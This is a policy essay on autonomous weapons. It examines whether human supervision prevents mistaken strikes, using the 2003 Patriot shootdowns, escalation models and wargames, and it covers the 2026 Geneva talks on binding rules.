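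Russia has argued that people should keep control over autonomous weapons but that each state should decide how. It has announced no change to this policy, but if Ukraine's investigators are right about the Molniya, Russian forces have used a drone that nobody could stop after launch. Russia may not see a contradiction, since its operators chose the target, a gas station, before the drone took off. Rivals would learn almost nothing about this weapon from Russia's published position alone.

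Ukraine is the hardest case for the theory that competition with a rival is enough to remove human control. It has apparently kept its requirement that a person make the final decision to strike, even though it has fewer soldiers than Russia, faces heavy jamming along the front, and has evidence that Russia is already using drones without a link to an operator.

Ukraine may still have people pick targets because terminal guidance already provides most of the military benefit of full autonomy. Ukraine also depends on foreign governments for money and weapons, and some of them might object to drones that select their own targets. Terminal guidance may not remain enough, because Russian jamming could start to cut the link to the drone before operators can see a target.

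## Whether supervised weapons are safer

Ukraine requires a person to make the final decision to strike. This rule protects civilians and friendly troops only if that person can catch the software's mistakes, which may not be possible. In 2003, Patriot air defence batteries with American crews at the controls shot down two friendly aircraft, killing three airmen. The investigations that followed are good evidence of how supervision fails and suggest which kinds are worth having.

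### What a supervisor could prevent

The simplest danger is an attack on the wrong target, such as a bus that the software mistakes for an army truck. An operator watching the video may notice the error and refuse or cancel the attack.

Software can also repeat the same mistake many times. Suppose an army sends out 200 drones whose software mistakes a new model of ambulance for an army truck, and 20 of the drones each encounter a different one. Without supervision, all 20 attack. If operators catch half of these mistakes and the encounters happen one at a time, the drones hit one ambulance on average before an operator notices the problem and grounds the rest. If operators catch only a fifth, the average is about four. If all 20 encounters happen at once, operators can't warn each other in time, so the drones hit 10 ambulances on average even if operators catch half of the mistakes.

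This calculation assumes that each operator judges independently. If the same course taught them all to trust the same symbol on the screen, they may all miss the same mistake.

Supervision is also meant to stop opposing weapons from escalating a crisis by reacting to each other faster than people can. This danger is much harder to study than the others, because no two armies have yet fought each other with large numbers of such weapons.

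### How opposing weapons could escalate a crisis

The physicist Jürgen Altmann and the political scientist Frank Sauer, who both favour a ban on autonomous weapons, set out the escalation argument in detail in *Autonomous Weapon Systems and Strategic Stability* (2017). They argue that the trouble starts with the advantage of speed, which leads each side to let its software decide when to shoot back so that it isn't slower than its rival.

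Suppose two rivals keep armed swarms close to each other during a political crisis. Each side's software has to respond to signs of an attack within a fraction of a second, because the enemy may destroy drones that respond more slowly. A malfunction, or a glint of sunlight that the software mistakes for a rocket flame, could start a fight that no leader ordered. Neither side can test for this in advance, because the outcome depends on how its software interacts with the enemy's.

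One illustration comes from online bookselling. In April 2011, two sellers' pricing programs drove the price of an out-of-print biology textbook on Amazon to $23.7 million. Two programs can produce such a result together even if each follows a harmless rule. If one always charges 1% less than its competitor and the other always charges 25% more, each round of price changes raises the price by about 24%, and a $100 book passes $23 million after 58 rounds.

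Autonomous weapons could quickly escalate an accident by responding to each other's attacks. In an invented example, two drone swarms each respond to every loss by destroying two enemy drones, and each round takes 5 seconds. One accidental shot leads to 1,024 losses in the tenth round, 50 seconds later. If supervisors on both sides stop their drones within 20 seconds, the exchange ends at the fourth round, with 16 losses in that round. If only one side stops, it may lose its whole swarm, so each supervisor has a strong reason not to stop first.

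During the Cold War, people had longer to think. Altmann and Sauer note that both superpowers received false warnings of nuclear attack, including one from sunlight reflected off clouds and another from training tapes loaded by accident. Officers had between ten minutes and several hours to check these alarms, and they did not retaliate.

Other researchers share the worry. According to CNAS (2021), Chinese scholars use the term battlefield "singularity" for the point at which combat outpaces human control, and some Americans talk about "hyperwar".

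The argument applies to a fairly narrow set of weapons, though. It requires both sides to have weapons that can return fire on their own and to station them near each other. Altmann and Sauer accept that the mechanism wouldn't work against an opponent without such weapons. A drone that searches a road for trucks isn't waiting for signs of an attack, so it could hit the wrong truck but would be unlikely to start an exchange of this kind.

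Some argue that drone swarms would tempt states to attack first, because drones are cheap, are hard to defend against in large numbers, and put none of the attacker's soldiers at risk. Swarms might also threaten a rival's nuclear forces. Supervision would do little to prevent such attacks, since a government that has decided to attack can order its operators to approve the targets.

### RAND's wargame

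RAND ran a wargame for its 2020 report *Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines*. In the scenario, China was the dominant power in East Asia, and the United States, Japan and South Korea were trying to balance against it. All four countries had AI and autonomous weapons. Yuna Huh Wong, the report's lead author, explains in RAND's *The Serious Side of Gaming* (2020) that the game explored whether decisions at machine speed could lead to escalation at machine speed.

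The Sasakawa Peace Foundation, a Japanese research body, gives a move-by-move account of a wargame. Japan and the United States held exercises near the Senkaku Islands, which Japan controls and China claims, with their ships' missile defences fully autonomous. China only watched. Later, a Chinese AI system sent one destroyer to blockade a single Japanese port. The blockade failed, and the Americans couldn't see the point of it.

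China then moved to unrestricted submarine warfare and sank an uncrewed Japanese cargo ship. When Japan and the United States sent aircraft to hunt the submarines, China shot down some uncrewed ones. In response, the allies sank a crewed submarine. These were the first deaths, and Wong recalls that it was "a different game after that". China fired missiles at the allied fleets, which took casualties and withdrew. China then declared victory.

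RAND concluded that the speed of autonomous systems had led to inadvertent escalation, and Wong said that the machines escalated in ways that people neither expected nor could manage. The moves that the foundation lists support a somewhat different conclusion. The AI's order confused the other side, and attacking uncrewed machines seemed like a small step, but the allies themselves decided to sink the submarine. The account includes no rapid exchange between machines, such as two swarms destroying each other within a minute.

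The game is also mixed evidence for supervision. The foundation reports that Japan and the United States mostly left decisions to people and put machines at risk, a combination that RAND considered less likely to cause escalation. China did the reverse. The allies' approach was safer, but it left them reacting to China's moves.

This was one exploratory game, and its result depended on who played. RAND recommended running more games. The AI the players imagined may also have behaved quite differently from any real system.

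A later set of crisis games gave less reason to worry. CSIS's *Algorithmic Stability* describes a randomised trial of simulations from early 2023, in which a rival's level of AI had no observable effect on players' strategy. Players still combined diplomacy, economic pressure and other tools. But the trial tested how people respond to uncertainty about a rival's AI, not what happens when two sides' weapons interact. Lonergan (2025), in *Exploring the Implications of Military Artificial Intelligence for Deterrence*, also sees a great deal of hype about how far military AI could transform deterrence.

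Altmann and Sauer's mechanism is plausible, but the wargames provide only weak evidence of how likely it is. There is much better evidence on whether a supervisor can prevent a single mistaken shot.

### What a supervisor needs

A supervisor needs four things before her judgement can make any difference:

- **Information.** She needs some way to check the software's conclusion, such as video or a report from another radar. If her screen shows only a symbol that means "missile", she can't tell whether the software is right.
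- **Time.** She has to notice that a decision is due, understand the situation, and act.
- **Authority.** She needs permission to refuse an attack and a control that does what she expects. If her superiors punish hesitation more than mistakes, she may have a veto and never use it.
- **A working link.** She has to be able to reach the weapon, and often also the people who know what else is in the area.

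The operator needs all four of these to catch a mistake. Suppose each is in place 90% of the time, independently of the others, and she judges correctly 90% of the time when she has all four. She then catches only 59% of the mistakes (0.9⁵). To catch 90%, the rate used in the earlier example about testing costs, she would need each requirement to be met about 98% of the time and to judge correctly about 98% of the time when they are.

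In practice they aren't independent, because a surprise attack with heavy jamming can remove her time, information and link together.

### The Tornado

Patriot is an American system of radars and missiles that shoots down aircraft and ballistic missiles. In semi-automatic mode, an operator must authorise each launch. In automatic mode, the system fires unless an operator stops it.

John Hawley, a psychologist at the US Army Research Laboratory, worked with Patriot for more than 35 years. In *Patriot Wars* (Hawley, 2017), he writes that one of the maker's engineers told him they had adapted the logic of its automatic mode from Safeguard, an earlier missile defence system. Safeguard was designed to fight the opening salvo of a nuclear war at the edge of space. Patriot works at lower altitudes, where there are many more friendly aircraft it could hit by mistake. When the Army first fielded Patriot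 in 1984, its guidance was not to use the automatic mode. The Army came to trust that mode after using it against Iraqi Scud missiles in 1991, and then reduced its crews' training and experience.

The British Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004) describes how a Patriot system misidentified a British Tornado as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars. The Tornado was returning to its base in Kuwait after a mission over Iraq, just before midnight GMT on 22 March 2003. As it began to descend, its flight path matched the Patriot computer's criteria for an anti-radiation missile, and a symbol on the Patriot crew's screen showed one coming straight at them.

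The battery sent a coded radio signal that friendly aircraft answer automatically. It received no reply, probably because a power failure had disabled the Tornado's equipment without any warning in the cockpit. The battery's crew had about a minute to decide whether to fire. They fired in self-defence and killed both men aboard the Tornado.

According to DVIDS's *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004), US Central Command found that the crew had followed the existing procedures, and attributed the misidentification to the aircraft's failed equipment. The British board of inquiry accepted that this failure had contributed, but it also found several faults on the American side:

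- The computer's criteria covered anti-radiation missiles from all over the world. The board thought that they should have been much narrower and based on what Iraq had.
- The crew's training had taught them to react quickly and trust the system, and had not focused on false alarms.
- The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States. The crew relied on a radio relay through a nearby battery and didn't have the full picture of the airspace.
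- The battery hadn't loaded the codes for another identification signal that all coalition aircraft used.

The board also concluded that the system would probably have reclassified the Tornado if the crew had waited, because the aircraft's flight path was changing. So the crew had time and authority, but lacked the information and communications to use them. The British account is the more useful of the two for judging supervision because it explains why a crew that followed the rules still made the wrong decision.

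### The F/A-18

Eleven days later, on 2 April, Patriot missiles shot down an American F/A-18 over Iraq and killed its pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White. Hawley gives this sequence:

1. After the loss of the Tornado, commanders left batteries in automatic mode but had them put their launchers on standby. The system couldn't fire until somebody made a launcher ready, which was supposed to give people a second look.
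2. Radio interference made the radar report a ballistic missile that didn't exist.
3. The tactical director at battalion headquarters ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready." He meant only to prepare.
4. The batteries were still in automatic mode, so the first launcher to become ready fired at once.
5. The interceptor turned on its own seeker to look for the missile, found the F/A-18 instead, and destroyed it.

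Commanders had in effect changed the weapon from one that people could veto to one that needed their approval. But the same action both prepared the battery to fire and approved an attack, so the director approved an attack without knowing it. A separate "fire" button might have saved White's life.

According to NBC News' *Navy jet misidentified before shootdown*, the official investigation found that two batteries had mistaken the jet for an Iraqi missile and soldiers had violated standard launch procedures. The published summary gave no details of the violations. Hawley believes the crews did what the Army had trained them to do. Both accounts could be true if the training no longer matched the written procedures.

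### What the reviews concluded about Patriot

Patriot did well against actual missiles. The Defense Science Board (2005), a committee that advises the Pentagon, found that batteries engaged all nine Iraqi missiles that threatened the areas they were defending. It counted eight successes and one probable success, and no missile caused damage or deaths. The board also mentions a third friendly-fire incident, in which the crew of an American aircraft mistook a Patriot battery for an enemy one and fired on it.

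The two shootdowns of friendly aircraft still made up 18% of Patriot's engagements (2 out of 11), a rate that the U.S. Army Research Laboratory called unacceptable. The share was high partly because there were few enemy missiles. Coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 missions, and the Defense Science Board estimated that Patriot batteries could have observed friendly aircraft millions of times. If there were two million observations, two mistakes would be an error rate of one in a million. A commander who heard only that the software was right 99.9999% of the time would have badly underestimated the danger to friendly aircraft.

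The board criticised a "largely automatic" operating procedure and crews who had learned to trust the software. It thought this design suited heavy missile attacks, not a sky with more than 4,000 friendly flights for each enemy missile, and recommended more human control. Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003) quotes the Army's admission in a briefing that, after 12 years of focusing on ballistic missiles, operators had lost some of the skills needed to track other aircraft.

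Taking decisions away from the crews also had a drawback. After the F/A-18 incident, the US Air Force withdrew the batteries' authority to fire without its permission, even in self-defence. Hawley points out that ballistic missiles often arrive too quickly for a crew to ask first, so the order effectively removed Patriot from the war, although luckily no more missiles came.

### Trusting the software too much

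Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it enough. The Army had taught the Patriot crews this habit, but people can also develop it without being told to trust a machine.

In their 2024 study *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn asked 9,000 adults in nine countries to identify aircraft, and gave some participants advice from an AI system or a human analyst. People who knew least about AI were slightly inclined to distrust it. Those who knew a little tended to rely on it too much, and this tendency levelled off among those who knew most.

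If soldiers behave the same way, a short course on an AI weapon could make them worse supervisors than no course. They may well not, because the participants were members of the public and no lives depended on their answers. Hawley's experience points in a similar direction, however. He considers an automated weapon with a badly trained crew to be fully automated in practice. An Army general described supervising such a weapon to him as "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic", and Hawley doubts that people can stay alert enough to do it reliably.

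More recently, in December 2024, the Navy cruiser USS Gettysburg shot down an F/A-18 from the nearby carrier Harry S. Truman and nearly hit another. According to Seck's *Five minutes of chaos*, the Navy has a code word for possible friendly fire, "bittersweet", but commanders saw the danger too late to use it. The case shows that a warship with a trained crew can still attack its own side, but it doesn't show that automation was at fault.

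### Comparing designs

An army can choose among several designs between constant human approval and none. An invented example shows how they compare.

Suppose software proposes 1,000 attacks, 950 on right targets and 50 on wrong ones. The operator reviews 80% of them in time. Of those she reviews, she rejects 70% of the wrong targets and, by mistake, 5% of the right ones. If she loses contact after approving an attack, there is a 1% chance that the target becomes a wrong one, for example because a civilian car pulls up beside it. If she stays in contact, assume that she notices the change and cancels the attack.

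The army could limit what the weapon may attack, where, and for how long, instead of relying on an operator. Suppose these limits exclude 80% of the wrong targets and 30% of the right ones.

| Design (invented numbers) | Right targets attacked | Wrong targets attacked |
|---|---|---|
| No supervision or limits | 950 | 50 |
| Operator can veto | 912 | 22 |
| Operator must approve | 722 | 12 |
| Operator approves, then loses contact | 715 | 19 |
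| Limits only | 665 | 10 |
| Limits and a veto | 638 | 4 |

Requiring approval of each target prevents more mistakes than a veto when the operator is busy. It also slows down a repeated error and prevents weapons from escalating a fight by themselves. In this example, it avoids 10 more wrong attacks than a veto but misses 190 more right targets. An army should prefer approval if it considers one wrong attack worse than missing 19 right targets. That could well be true when the wrong targets are buses, but not when the right targets are missiles about to hit a ship.

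A veto window, in which an operator can stop an attack, preserves most of the weapon's effectiveness. A short window can work against fast threats but may be useless for supervision. The experiment by Cummings and Mitchell suggests that even a long window fails if the operator doesn't notice that an attack is under way. The window helps prevent escalation only if the operator can act before the other side's weapons respond.

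Having an operator approve an attack before the link is lost suits heavy jamming, but the operator can't respond to later changes, so the delay between approval and impact matters a lot. If the chance of a dangerous change is 1% in every 15 seconds, the risk is 1% for a drone that covers its last 300 metres in the 15 seconds after approval, and 33% for one that flies for another ten minutes.

Limits on area, duration and target type make a weapon safer even if nobody is supervising it. A drone that may attack only armoured vehicles on a closed stretch of road for 20 minutes has few chances to hit a bus. An army can reduce repeated errors by sending out ten drones and studying the results before it sends more. To reduce the risk of escalation, it can keep armed drones away from a rival's forces in peacetime or prevent them from returning fire. Participants in a 2024 wargame by CNAS and the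 Hoover Institution thought safety rules for uncrewed vehicles would be worthwhile even if China didn't adopt them, according to Breaking Defense.

A weapon restricted to a set area, such as one road, will not attack good targets just outside it. An enemy who works out the limits can move his tanks to another road. The weapon is also still fully autonomous if nobody can stop it after launch, however carefully its users chose the road.

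Every design also needs a default for when the weapon loses contact with its operator. A drone that breaks off and flies home is safest for bystanders, but this lets the enemy protect any target with a jammer. A reasonable compromise is for the drone to finish an attack that an operator has just approved and break off in all other cases.

Automation bias can remove much of this benefit. If the operator in the example rejects only 20% of the wrong targets she sees, instead of 70%, the number of wrong attacks rises from 12 to 32 with approval and from 22 to 42 with a veto. Approval then prevents 18 of the 50 wrong attacks, but she catches only 8 of them. The other 10 don't happen because she never reviews those targets, so they aren't approved. The army would also miss more than 200 right targets by requiring approval.

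### Whether machines could behave better than soldiers

Ronald Arkin, a roboticist at the Georgia Institute of Technology, argues that software could guard against the dangers of human control, the opposite of what this section has assumed so far. In his view, imperfect robots would still be an improvement if they obeyed the laws of war better than soldiers, who often obey them badly.

According to Altmann and Sauer, supporters of autonomous weapons argue that a machine feels no fear or stress and doesn't overreact. It also has no instinct for self-preservation, so it can wait before returning fire, when a soldier might shoot first. Supporters hope this would also make machines better at telling civilians from fighters.

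The Tornado case gives this argument some support. The crew fired because they believed a missile was about to hit them, and waiting would probably have saved the aircraft. An army could let a battery with nobody near it wait a little longer, because it would lose only equipment if the guess was wrong. But the error began with the computer, which had already classified the Tornado as a missile. An autonomous battery with the same criteria and an order to fire early would have shot it down too.

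Critics reply that software can't reliably tell civilians from combatants or judge whether the harm to civilians would be out of proportion to the military gain. Altmann and Sauer reported this objection in 2017, and image recognition has improved since then. The objection is still strong when the answer depends on someone's intent, such as whether a man with a rifle is trying to surrender.

Arkin's comparison also leaves out the most relevant alternative, which is remote control. An operator who watches through a drone's camera from a safe distance isn't under fire, so she can wait and look again, as a robot could. Remote control therefore already provides much of the restraint that he hopes to get from autonomy, although drone pilots near a front line can be in danger themselves.

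What an autonomous weapon attacks also depends on how its users set it. The Ukrainian drones in the reported test near Bakhmut had no fear or anger, which Arkin considers an advantage, but their users had set them to attack everything in the area. A soldier may refuse such an order, and during the Cold War false alarms, people's doubts prevented escalation.

The strongest part of Arkin's case doesn't require full autonomy. He has proposed an "ethical governor", software that blocks a robot's attack if it would break the rules. An army could add similar software to a supervised weapon, so that an attack goes ahead only if the operator approves it and the software doesn't block it. This would catch some of the operator's mistakes without letting the weapon start an attack itself, but it would also block some lawful attacks.

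Some critics would object to a fully autonomous weapon even if it made fewer mistakes than any soldier, because they think letting an algorithm decide to kill someone violates human dignity.

### Someone to blame

A more cynical objection to supervision is that it often gives a military somebody to blame without giving that person any control. Hawley's account of the F/A-18 case supports this. An Army board recommended a formal reprimand for the tactical director because he hadn't aborted the interceptor after launch. The board thought he had enough evidence to do so. Hawley considered this hindsight, since the crews had acted as the Army had trained them to, on false information from a system the Army had told them to trust.

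White's father, who had been a combat pilot in Vietnam, took a similar view. "I personally do not hold these young men responsible," he said in a Washington Post report that the AI Incident Database reproduces.

According to Hawley, American air defences have had to operate under "positive human control" for roughly 20 years, but nobody has clearly defined the phrase. He says decision-makers and developers consider the requirement met even if the control amounts to little more than "a warm body" at the controls. An official could also claim that the operator with one veto and 30 simultaneous attacks meets the requirement, although she never saw 21 of the attacks for which she is formally responsible.

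This is a good objection to nominal supervision, but removing the supervisor doesn't settle who is to blame. Altmann and Sauer note that it is unclear who would be legally responsible for a fully autonomous weapon's mistakes, since a machine can't be court-martialed. In the Patriot cases, much of the responsibility lay with people outside the control room, including those who set the criteria and those who cut the training. An inquiry can examine their decisions whether or not an operator was present.

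A military can also measure whether its supervisors have any control by planting mistakes in exercises, without telling the operators, and counting how many they catch. If the operators approve nearly all the mistakes, the military should change the display, the training or the number of weapons each operator handles before it reprimands anyone. The Army did some of this after 2003, adding more oversight to Patriot's chain of decisions, teaching trainees to question the system's identifications, and having them practise on incidents like the shootdowns. But Hawley wrote in 2017 that the Army had not substantially increased training time, and that the training was still too short for such a complex job.

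## Whether states could agree to keep weapons supervised

An operator who can refuse attacks will sometimes refuse useful ones. A state may accept that loss only if it expects its rivals to accept it too, so an agreement might keep supervisors in place where national rules alone would not. An agreement that both sides can verify may be enough in an assurance game, but in a prisoner's dilemma a state will keep its weapons supervised only if it expects to lose more later by cheating than it would gain now.

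### How the future can support restraint

Suppose two states play the earlier prisoner's dilemma every year. Each gets 3 points a year while both keep their weapons supervised. A state that secretly switches to full autonomy gets 4 a year until its rival finds out. The rival permanently automates too, and both get 1 a year from then on.

Let *w* be the weight a state gives to next year compared with this year, so that at 0.9 a point next year is worth 0.9 points now. If the rival takes *k* years to notice, the cheat gains 1 point in each of those years and loses 2 points in every later year. The gains add up to (1 − *w*ᵏ)/(1 − *w*) and the losses to 2*w*ᵏ/(1 − *w*). Restraint is at least as good as cheating when

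*w*ᵏ ≥ 1/3

A weight of 0.33 is enough if the rival notices after one year, but the state needs a weight of about 0.80 if the rival takes five years to notice.

The result also depends on how much a state gains by cheating. The table adds one case where cheating is worth only 3.5 points a year and another where it is worth 10 because surprise might win a war.

| Years before the rival notices | Weight needed if cheating pays 4 | If it pays 3.5 | If it pays 10 |
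|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.33 | 0.20 | 0.78 |
| 2 | 0.58 | 0.45 | 0.88 |
| 5 | 0.80 | 0.72 | 0.95 |
| 10 | 0.90 | 0.85 | 0.98 |

An agreement can therefore work by exposing cheats sooner or by making cheating less profitable.

The weight depends on the risk of war as well as on patience, so a government that expects to be at war next month has almost no reason to hold back. A government might value next year at 0.95 but see a 30% chance each year of a war that would end the agreement. Its effective weight is then about 0.67 (0.95 × 0.7), and with the original payoffs restraint holds only if the rival would notice cheating within two years.

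False alarms can also end an agreement. If there is a 5% chance each year that one state wrongly concludes the other has cheated and retaliates permanently, the agreement has only about a 60% chance of lasting ten years. A milder response would let the agreement survive more mistakes but would deter cheating less.

### Why cheating is hard to detect

Supervised and unsupervised drones may differ only in software, so an inspector would have to check which program a drone is running, and its owner could load another after the inspection. States also have good reason to hide their target recognition code from rivals, who may learn how to fool it by studying it.

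A state that agreed to keep its weapons supervised could comply in peacetime while storing software that would let them operate unsupervised in a war. Inspectors would find no breach because the state would not yet have broken the agreement. Once fighting started, the other side would need to detect the change within days, and by then neither side might care much about the agreement.

The physicists Mark Gubrud and Jürgen Altmann proposed a way around some of these difficulties in *Compliance Measures for an Autonomous Weapons Convention* (2013). An international body would ask a state to prove that a person had controlled a particular attack, instead of searching the weapon for forbidden software. The state would keep a tamper-proof record of what the operator saw and did, and give the body only a hash of the record, a short code calculated from it. Nobody can work out the record from the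 hash, but changing the record would change the hash. If an attack later looked suspicious, the body could ask for the record and check that it still matched the hash.

This would catch a state that invents an approval after the fact. It also suits weapons that lose contact once the operator has approved a target, because the operator can keep the record when the drone explodes. The body could check a random sample instead of every attack. If 1% of attacks had no valid approval, a sample of 300 would include at least one of them about 95% of the time.

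However, the body can't sample only from the records a state has filed, because a state that was cheating wouldn't file any for its unsupervised attacks. It also needs reports from the other side or from people near the explosion, and a way to establish whose weapon it was. A record can't prove that the operator thought about her decision, though it could show that she approved 30 attacks in 90 seconds, which would be a warning sign.

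Inspectors could also attend tests and exercises, jam a drone's link, and see whether it breaks off its attack. The host might install the supervised software just for the inspection, so unannounced visits would be more useful, though governments would be more reluctant to accept them. Large test programmes are harder to hide, but a state willing to use a badly tested weapon wouldn't need one. A more careful state could collect much of its data legally from supervised drones.

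The remaining option is to limit things that outsiders can see, such as the number of armed drones, their size, or where they operate. Satellites can count warships and jet-powered drones on an airfield, but not small drones from hundreds of workshops. Limiting numbers reduces the gain from cheating, as in the 3.5-point column of the table, although it doesn't reveal what the software does. A state with 500 drones gains less by switching them all to full autonomy than a state with 500,000.

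States could also require every armed drone to carry a working radio receiver. As with the Molniya wreckage in Ukraine, it is much easier to establish that an antenna is missing than to determine what the code does. A state could evade the rule with a dummy antenna or software that ignores commands to stop, so a receiver would be useful evidence only alongside records or tests.

### The text that experts agreed in September

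States have discussed autonomous weapons since 2014 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a treaty with 128 parties that restricts particular types of weapon. The parties decide by consensus, so any one of them can block a decision. A group of government experts spent 2024 to 2026 drafting elements of a possible agreement.

GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), a draft from December 2025, described a lethal autonomous weapon as one that can "identify, select, and engage a target" without intervention. Like the American definition, this seems to include weapons whose operators can only cancel an attack. No part of the draft was final until the group had agreed on everything.

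The last session ran from 31 August to 4 September 2026. Most countries supported the draft, but the United States and Russia proposed late changes and deletions, according to Military Times' *Opposition by US and Russia raises doubts over autonomous weapons talks outcome* (2026). UNODA, the United Nations disarmament office, lists a revised draft from 3 September.

According to Politis' *Όπλα AI χωρίς «φρένο»*, a Cypriot summary of a Washington Post report, the final version no longer mentioned the design and development of weapons, ethical concerns, or whether a weapon is predictable, reliable, explainable and traceable. Traceability means being able to reconstruct how a weapon came to attack something, so cutting that reference removed an obvious basis for the records that Gubrud and Altmann wanted. RBC-Ukraine reports that the two delegations also removed a requirement for a person to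 check AI-identified targets before a strike.

The experts did keep a statement that human judgement and control are necessary to comply with the laws of war. Human Rights Watch (2026) had urged states to preserve the paragraph on human control. But governments don't agree on what the statement means. According to a United Nations transcript, Turkey's delegate said the statement created no new legal standard and didn't require "constant direct human control" at every phase of a weapon's use. On that reading, a state could field a drone that nobody can recall and still say it accepts human control.

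### What the November conference decided

The parties met in Geneva from 16 November for the Seventh Review Conference, which they hold every five years. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama wanted a binding protocol within a year. António Guterres, the United Nations secretary-general, had hoped for one by the end of 2026.

On the first day, Russia objected to observers such as the European Union and campaign groups joining the debate, which stopped the conference from adopting an agenda, according to The Straits Times' *Russia plunges UN killer robot talks into ‘procedural impasse’*. Diplomats told the Guardian, according to RBC-Ukraine, that the Russian delegation deliberately dragged out the talks while the Americans looked for a statement everyone could accept.

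The conference ended on 21 November. The parties agreed to "elaborate" an instrument by 2028 but did not commit to binding rules, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Nations agree to extend U.N. talks on AI killer robots* (2026). Julien Thöni, the Swiss diplomat who presided, said that some countries had rejected the word "negotiate", according to Banner and Backbone's *Banner Brief*, a blog that collects press reports on the talks. A News reports that the experts will develop the instrument over two years and recommend its legal status, and that it could still be a binding protocol.

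Izumi Nakamitsu, the United Nations disarmament chief, called this a "significant achievement" but accepted that people could view it less favourably. The campaign group Stop Killer Robots called the mandate "watered-down". A comparison with the previous review conference partly supports both views. In 2021 the parties also agreed to "elaborate", but only "possible measures", over ten days of meetings the following year, according to Human Rights Watch's *Killer Robots* (2021). They now have a text, a deadline and the stated goal of an instrument. But the experts will again have to agree by consensus, so the states that resisted a treaty in 2026 can resist it again in 2028.

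### Where the main states stand

Russia says existing law applies fully to autonomous weapons and doesn't need adapting. Its delegate, Konstantin Vorontsov, suggested further work on terminology, on how the law applies, and on human control, according to Kommersant, a Russian newspaper. Vadim Kozyulin, a researcher at the Russian foreign ministry's Diplomatic Academy, told the paper that Moscow also fears that rules against "killer robots" would cover highly automated weapons it already has. This is a fair concern about a loosely worded ban, since guns such as Phalanx attack without approval. States could address it by exempting defences against missiles, as the American directive largely does.

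The United States also says that existing law is enough. According to Vesti.bg, a Bulgarian site relaying Newsweek, it proposed five more years of expert work towards a non-binding instrument in a working paper of 4 November. Its main reasons were that states can adopt and update non-binding rules faster and that a treaty would create separate legal regimes for the states that ratify it. It also argued that autonomy, used properly, can reduce the risk to civilians.

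The second reason stems from an older American fear, summarised by Breaking Defense (2023), that a treaty would hobble only the countries that comply. That is a serious objection to a treaty nobody can verify, but non-binding guidance puts a state that follows it at just as much of a disadvantage against a state that doesn't.

China's position is harder to determine. In 2021 Human Rights Watch counted it among 40 countries calling for new law, but "on use only". In October 2026 it abstained on a United Nations resolution in favour of negotiations, yet RBC-Ukraine lists it among the states that supported a new protocol in Geneva or were ready to support one. Laure de Roucy-Rochegonde of the French Institute of International Relations calls this "carefully cultivated ambiguity". These positions are consistent if China would accept a ban on using a narrowly defined class of weapons but wants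 to stay free to build them. Such a ban would be very hard to rely on, because a state could legally stockpile the weapons and break the agreement only when it first used them.

In that October vote, 163 states backed the resolution in the General Assembly's First Committee, which deals with disarmament. The United States, Russia, Belarus, Israel and North Korea voted against, and nine states abstained. Stop Killer Robots (2025) reported 156 votes for the previous year's resolution, so the 2026 resolution won slightly more votes while asking for more. The earlier text, UN General Assembly's *Lethal autonomous weapons systems* (2025), only asked the experts to complete their work "with a view to future negotiations".

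These resolutions are not binding, and a state can vote for negotiations without wanting a treaty. Stop Killer Robots (2026) reports that by August 2026, over 70 states had said they were ready to negotiate from the experts' text. They included 66 of the convention's 128 parties.

Accounts of the middle group differ on France and Germany. The Guardian listed them among the countries that preferred a non-binding agreement, along with Britain, Japan, South Korea and Turkey. The American broadcaster NPR counted them among at least 50 countries that wanted a strict timetable for binding rules. France and Germany had both joined a working paper by Brazil, Belgium, Ireland, Norway and Switzerland (2025) on behalf of 44 states ready to negotiate, which fits NPR's account better. Their diplomats may still have settled for less in the final hours.

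### A partial ban or voluntary guidance

The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) wants to ban autonomous weapons whose effects users can't predict well enough, and those designed or used to target people. It would restrict other autonomous weapons to targets that are military by nature, such as tanks (ICRC, 2026). That would rule out bridges and houses, which become military targets only because of how an army uses them.

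Under these rules, a ship could still defend itself against missiles automatically. The ten Ukrainian drones that reportedly attacked whatever they found near Bakhmut would be illegal, and so would a drone that picked out a propane tank at a gas station. But a drone that hunts armoured vehicles on a closed road might be allowed, even if nobody could recall it. Since 2021 the ICRC has therefore also called for effective human supervision of the permitted weapons, with time to intervene and switch them off. If states adopted the bans without the supervision requirement, they would protect many civilians but would not keep weapons supervised.

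The bans would still let armies use fully autonomous weapons against mobile launchers behind wide-area jamming, because the launchers are military by nature. These targets present the strongest military case for full autonomy, so an army that could still attack them would have less to gain from cheating. It would still be tempted, because much of the fighting in Ukraine consists of drones chasing individual soldiers. A rule requiring predictability would be difficult to enforce. A tester can measure how often a drone goes wrong on a range, but states would have to agree on an acceptable error rate and on what counts as a fair test.

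The ICRC thought the experts' summer draft captured much of what states had agreed, and its *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) asked them to keep those elements. The September cuts moved the text further from what the ICRC wanted.

Non-binding guidance, which the United States prefers, would be quicker to agree on and would probably attract more of the states that build these weapons. It could help in an assurance game. If the United States and China each published how their drones behave after losing contact, and invited the other to watch an exercise, each might become more confident that the other keeps operators supervising its drones. Guidance does little in a prisoner's dilemma, because it neither exposes nor punishes cheating. Human Rights Watch opposed voluntary measures in 2021, arguing that they would make widespread use of the weapons more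 likely.

### Landmines and a treaty without the largest powers

States that want binding rules could also negotiate a treaty among themselves outside the CCW. Human Rights Watch's *Killer Robots* (2022) recommends either an independent process or the General Assembly, where no single state can block a text. The models are the treaties banning landmines, cluster munitions and nuclear weapons. In November, Bonnie Docherty of Human Rights Watch argued against the American five-year plan, pointing out that states can negotiate a treaty in 15 months.

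In News' *No clear mandate for negotiations on outlawing killer robots* (2021), diplomats objected that a ban is of little use if only countries that don't make the weapons join it.

Landmines show that this objection is partly wrong. In 1997, after talks in the CCW had produced only weak limits, a group of states negotiated a complete ban on antipersonnel mines. More than 160 countries eventually joined, but not the United States, Russia, China or India. The treaty still changed how some countries outside it behaved. The United States, which had stopped exporting such mines in 1992, hardly used them for decades, though its own policy and the kind of wars it fought were also major reasons.

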